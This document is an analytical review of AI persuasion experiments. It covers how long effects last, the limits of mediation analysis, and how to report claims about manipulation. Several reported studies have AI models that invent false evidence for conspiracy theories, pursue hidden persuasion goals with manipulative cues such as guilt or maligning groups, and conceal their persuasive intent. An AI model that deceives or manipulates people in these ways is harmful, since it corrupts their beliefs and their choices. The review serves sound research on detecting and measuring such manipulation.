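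Randomly assigning the amount of exposure avoids this selection. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to either a conversation or a single message. Researchers could also randomly cap conversations at three or eight turns. This would measure the effect of offering more turns, since people can still leave early. If researchers randomize before every message, the comparison at turn 5 is fair among people who reached turn 5, but it doesn't apply to those who had already left.

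The 2026 experiments provide some evidence that a conversation's length alone has little effect on persuasion. The speed-restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, although Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI's conversations lasted 6.4 turns and the debaters' 4.7. Extra turns may still matter when each contains much more text.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from these experiments to rate the same policies again. The follow-up, which they had not preregistered, covered 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations.

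| | Immediate effect (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp) | 95% interval at follow-up | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

The AI remained 1.5 pp more persuasive than people (0.5 to 2.4), but its advantage in raising money did not last. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received a new £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave.

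The AI's effects on attitudes faded no faster than those of human persuaders, even though its long, instant messages may have left less opportunity for scrutiny. This is only weak evidence against the theory that less scrutinized persuasion fades faster. The intervals are wide enough that the AI could have retained 20% of its effect and humans 25%. Both effects had nearly disappeared after ten months, so a difference in how fast they faded would be hard to see, and a follow-up after a few weeks would be more sensitive. The researchers also did not randomize scrutiny, and AI and human persuaders differ in many other ways. Comparing the restricted and unrestricted AI over time would be a better test.

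Lin and colleagues treated persistence as a mediation problem. More than a month after the American election conversations, they asked participants about their candidate preference again, and 84% responded. In their model, the assigned AI changes the preference measured immediately afterwards, which then influences the preference at follow-up. The coefficient for the second step was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44), which they interpret as about a third of the effect persisting. The indirect effect was 0.82 points (0.44 to 1.38). When they assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original preference, the coefficient fell to 0.25 and the indirect effect to 0.72 points.

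In a direct comparison at follow-up, the difference between the two groups was 26% of the original effect and was not statistically significant. Lin and colleagues prefer the mediation model because it has more statistical power. They acknowledge that it is correlational but consider confounding very unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings.

Random error in the ratings could produce much the same coefficient. Two ratings measure a stable opinion more accurately than one, so the second rating helps to predict the third even if no persuasion lasts. Suppose real preferences have a standard deviation of 30 points across people, the random error in each rating has one of 5, and the conversation's immediate effect, which vanishes within a month, also has one of 5. The regression, which adjusts for the first rating, would then give the second rating a coefficient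 of 0.33.

Lin and colleagues ran simulations to support their method, but these could not reveal this problem because they contained no random error in the first two ratings. A neutral control group would show how large the coefficient is when nobody has tried to persuade the participants. Without one, the direct comparison is more reliable. It does not show whether any of the effect on candidate preference lasted, although participants who had talked with the pro-Harris AI were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris (0.4 to 5.5).

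## Judging whether the influence was manipulation

If an evaluation finds that 8 of an AI's 10 points of persuasion passed through its arguments and 1 through trust, this doesn't establish that the influence was mostly legitimate. Nor would the reverse split establish that it was manipulation. Arguments may persuade people without giving them good reasons, and trust may persuade them without bypassing their reasoning.

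### Arguments that mislead

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which an AI argued for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about, show how well bad arguments can work. In the first two experiments, the AI had permission to invent evidence. In the third, it had instructions to use only accurate arguments. Belief moved as follows on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Rise when the AI promoted the theory | Fall when the AI argued against it | False claims when promoting |
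|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first experiment, participants rated the strength of the promoting AI's arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI's. They also rated the promoting AI higher for giving them new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking. The second experiment gave similar ratings, but the difference in trust was not significant. An analysis pooling all four experiments reports higher ratings for debunking, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the finding is best limited to the first two experiments. A mediation analysis based on those ratings would probably have attributed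 much of the promoting AI's influence to "arguments", although about a quarter of that AI's checkable claims were false.

Listeners seem unable to correct for inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccuracy was barely correlated with participants' sense of being lied to (r = 0.05), and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If the number of claims works as a cue, some of the effect through "arguments" does not depend on their content.

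The accuracy instruction cut the promoting AI's effect by almost two thirds, probably because the AI sometimes didn't argue for the theory and otherwise had a weaker case when limited to accurate claims, not because listeners noticed the difference. In the 14.8% of conversations where it didn't argue for the theory, belief fell by 14.4 points on average. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction in the AI's effect largely to these conversations, but their figures suggest that they account for a bit less than half of it. In the remaining conversations, belief rose by roughly 8 points, compared with about 12 without the instruction.

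Accurate claims can still mislead. An AI could, for example, list real government cover-ups and leave out the evidence against the alleged cover-up it is promoting. Philosophers call this paltering, and a fact-checker who rates claims one at a time will miss it. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the promoting AI raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

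### Trust that people have reason to give

A listener who can't check a claim has to judge it partly by its source, and Bayes' theorem shows how much difference the source should make. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a policy would lower rents, and an adviser tells her that it would. A reliable adviser says this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so the advice multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability to 73%. If those rates are 55% and 45% instead, the same advice raises the probability only to 45%. A mediation analysis could count the 28-point difference as influence through trust, even though the listener should take the adviser's reliability into account.

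*Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (Karabelnicoff and Madsen, 2025) tested whether people weigh arguments and sources in roughly this way. The 232 professionals in the analysis each read four exchanges in which one employee emailed advice to another. The sender was reliable or unreliable, and the argument rested on data or on personal opinion. For half the participants, the advice ended with the words "(Edited by ChatGPT)". Before and after reading each exchange, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the recipient was to follow the advice.

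The change in this rating was 20.9 points higher with a reliable sender, 18.7 points higher with a strong argument, and 7.2 points lower with the ChatGPT label. Reliability and argument strength also reinforced each other, as the Bayesian model predicts. The label did not detectably change how much weight people gave to either. The model's predictions explained about 86% of the variation in final ratings, with or without the label.

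The close fit shows that ratings rose and fell with the predictions, but not that people updated by the right amount. Participants were also predicting what somebody else would do, and the scenarios told them how reliable the sender was, whereas a chatbot user has to judge that for herself. Still, the result makes it hard to treat every effect of trust as a failure of reasoning. It also means that arguments and trust can interact even in a perfectly rational listener, so the share credited to each depends on which effect the evaluator chooses to estimate.

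Trust is warranted only if it depends on how reliable the AI is, and the conspiracy experiments give reason to doubt that it does. Trust in AI rose at least as much after the misleading conversations as after the debunking ones. People who trusted AI more beforehand were also easier to persuade in either direction. An evaluator could test this by randomly varying the AI's accuracy and checking whether trust changes with it.

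"Trust" also covers different attitudes. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured emotional trust separately from trust in the AI's competence, and the two predicted changes in participants' confidence in experts in opposite directions (standardized coefficients of −0.20 and 0.20). If the two kinds of trust are strongly correlated, the opposite signs may be a statistical artefact. But relying on an adviser's competence is easier to defend than relying on affection for it, so a questionnaire should measure both.

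### Why the route still matters

The distinction between arguments and trust is still useful, because other people can check an argument, answer it and correct it. After the first conspiracy experiment, a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims that the first AI had made to promote the theory. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. Participants also learned that the first AI had probably misled them, so the rebuttals may not have caused the whole drop. But if a participant had come to believe the theory because she liked the AI, there would have been no claims to rebut.

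Influence through arguments can also be made to favour the truth. The accuracy instruction made arguments for conspiracy theories much less persuasive, while arguments against them stayed about as persuasive as before. A rule about warmth would not favour the truth in this way, because flattery can help persuade people of any conclusion.

Some familiar forms of manipulation work through a relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes the example of emotional blackmail, in which someone threatens to sulk or withdraw his friendship unless he gets his way. A companion chatbot that users are fond of could do the same. A large effect through rapport is therefore a good reason to read the transcripts, but it does not prove that they contain manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats distinguishing harmful manipulation from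 legitimate influence as an open problem. Mediation analysis does not solve it, but evaluators can use the results to decide whether to look harder at the truth of the arguments or at whether the AI deserved the trust.

### More manipulative cues, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues looked for manipulation directly. Their nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, randomly assigned to three conditions:

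- In the explicit condition, the AI had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- In the non-explicit condition, it had a hidden goal but no instructions about cues, and it was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- In the control condition, participants read flip cards that favoured one side.

The experiments covered three domains. In public policy, participants could sign a petition and give part of their bonus to a non-profit. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could stake a real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial. The non-profits, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned afterwards.

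The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. At least one of the eight cues appeared in 30.3% of the AI's responses in the explicit condition and 8.8% in the non-explicit one. The outcomes differed much less:

| Policy outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
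| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

"Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. "Flipped" covers people who began on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

None of the differences between the two AI conditions in this table is statistically significant, but the data are still consistent with an advantage for the explicit condition of about 6 points in strengthened beliefs and 9 in flipped ones. The two prompts also differed in ways other than the cues they produced. If cues persuaded some people but replaced better arguments, the two effects could cancel out.

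Across all domains, the explicit and non-explicit AI conditions differed significantly in 3 of 12 comparisons, each time in favour of the explicit condition. In finance, the explicit AI strengthened the beliefs of 49% of people, compared with 42% for the non-explicit AI. In health, it strengthened beliefs in 59% compared with 50%, and flipped them in 55% compared with 41%. The non-explicit health AI also strengthened fewer beliefs than the flip cards did (58%). Participants rated it less knowledgeable and less helpful than the explicit one, so the gap between them need not be due to manipulative cues. Without cue counts in health or finance, we can't tell how much the cues contributed.

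Akbulut and colleagues also correlated individual cues with outcomes. Participants tended to change less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the AI maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't establish how effective each cue was, because the AI chose its cues in response to the listener, as it did its strategies in the election study by Lin and colleagues.

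Comparing people who heard an emotional appeal with people who didn't can make the appeal look counterproductive when it actually works. Suppose an appeal to guilt raises everyone's chance of changing their mind by 5 percentage points. Without it, 20% of stubborn people and 60% of open-minded people would change. There are equal numbers of each, and the AI tries guilt on 60% of the stubborn and 20% of the open-minded. Then 35% of people who hear the appeal change their minds, compared with 47% of those who don't. The appeal seems to lower the chance of change by about 12 points because the AI used it mostly on stubborn people.

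The analysis also counts a cue that occurred anywhere in the conversation, even after the listener had made up her mind. The researchers did not correct for testing many cues and outcomes, and the language model that detected the cues was unreliable in borderline cases. Finding out which cues work would require randomly assigning them one at a time.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

A route that explains a change of opinion may not explain what people do next. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. An AI tried to persuade each participant in the treatment groups to sign a real petition, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment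 and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8), so a moderate correlation remains possible.

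Of the strategies tested in the second experiment, prompting the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at gaining signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while a prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. In both experiments, how much participants felt they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

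One reason may be that the two outcomes involve different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did. These supporters already agreed with the petition, so they needed only a prompt to sign it.

The fourth conspiracy experiment found a similar gap. Three of its four AI models moved beliefs substantially in both directions, but only debunking had a large effect on the social media posts that participants said they would share. Debunking conversations cut the proportion of people willing to post in favour of a theory by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations promoting a theory raised that proportion by at most 8.8 points, and no increase was statistically significant.

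An evaluator who finds that evidence changed people's attitudes therefore can't assume that it also produced the signatures. Those may have come from strategies closer to pressure, such as leading people through a series of growing commitments or asking them to imagine regretting inaction. Each outcome needs its own analysis. Mediation analysis would also miss that the AI was instructed in all the persuasive conversations not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

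### What to report

Suppose a company announces that its assistant "persuades by argument and does not manipulate", because 80% of its effect passes through argument strength. In its experiment, 600 people had a neutral chat, 600 had a persuasive conversation about housing policy, and 600 had the same kind of conversation with an AI told to use only accurate claims. The table lists what a report making this claim should include and what the company has.

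| Item | What to report | The company's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The effect estimated, in points, with its interval and control condition | A total effect of 10 pp (8.3 to 11.7) against a neutral chat, with a natural indirect effect of 8 pp through perceived argument strength |
| Measures | The source, timing and reliability of each measure | One question about argument strength, asked after the final attitude rating, so being convinced may have raised the answers |
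| Assumptions | Confounders measured beforehand, the order of the mediators and any exclusion restriction | Adjusts for age and prior attitude but not agreeableness or general trust in AI, and assumes that trust does not make arguments seem stronger |
| Sensitivity | How strong a hidden cause would overturn the result, and which errors the analysis does not cover | The indirect effect reaches zero at an error correlation of 0.45, but this does not cover attitudes influencing the ratings |
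| Accuracy | The share of false claims, any misleading omissions and the effect of requiring accuracy | 25% of claims were false, requiring accuracy cut the effect by 4 pp (2.3 to 5.7), and nobody checked for omissions |
| Wording | The strongest conclusion that the design supports | "Persuades by argument" is too strong |

The right wording depends mainly on what the researchers randomized:

| Design | Wording it can support |
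|---|---|
| Random conversation, with the mediator measured afterwards | "The conversation changed attitudes and raised trust. People who reported more trust changed more." |
| The same, with the mediator measured before the attitude, good background measures and a sensitivity analysis | "If our assumptions hold, about 3 points passed through trust." |
| Random strategy prompts | "The AI persuaded more when we told it to use evidence than when we told it to tell stories." |
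| One feature removed at random | "Forbidding facts reduced the effect by 7 points." |
| Arguments and manner randomized separately in fixed texts | "Warm wording made these arguments 3 points more persuasive." |

The company could defend writing: "The conversation raised support by 10 points. Telling the AI to use only accurate claims reduced this to 6. People who found the case stronger also changed their minds more, but we don't know which came first." It could not say that the assistant does not manipulate, because a quarter of the claims misinformed people and the AI was 4 points less persuasive when it was told to use only accurate claims. The other 6 points may be legitimate, but someone would have to check the transcripts for omissions and manipulative cues before the company could say so.
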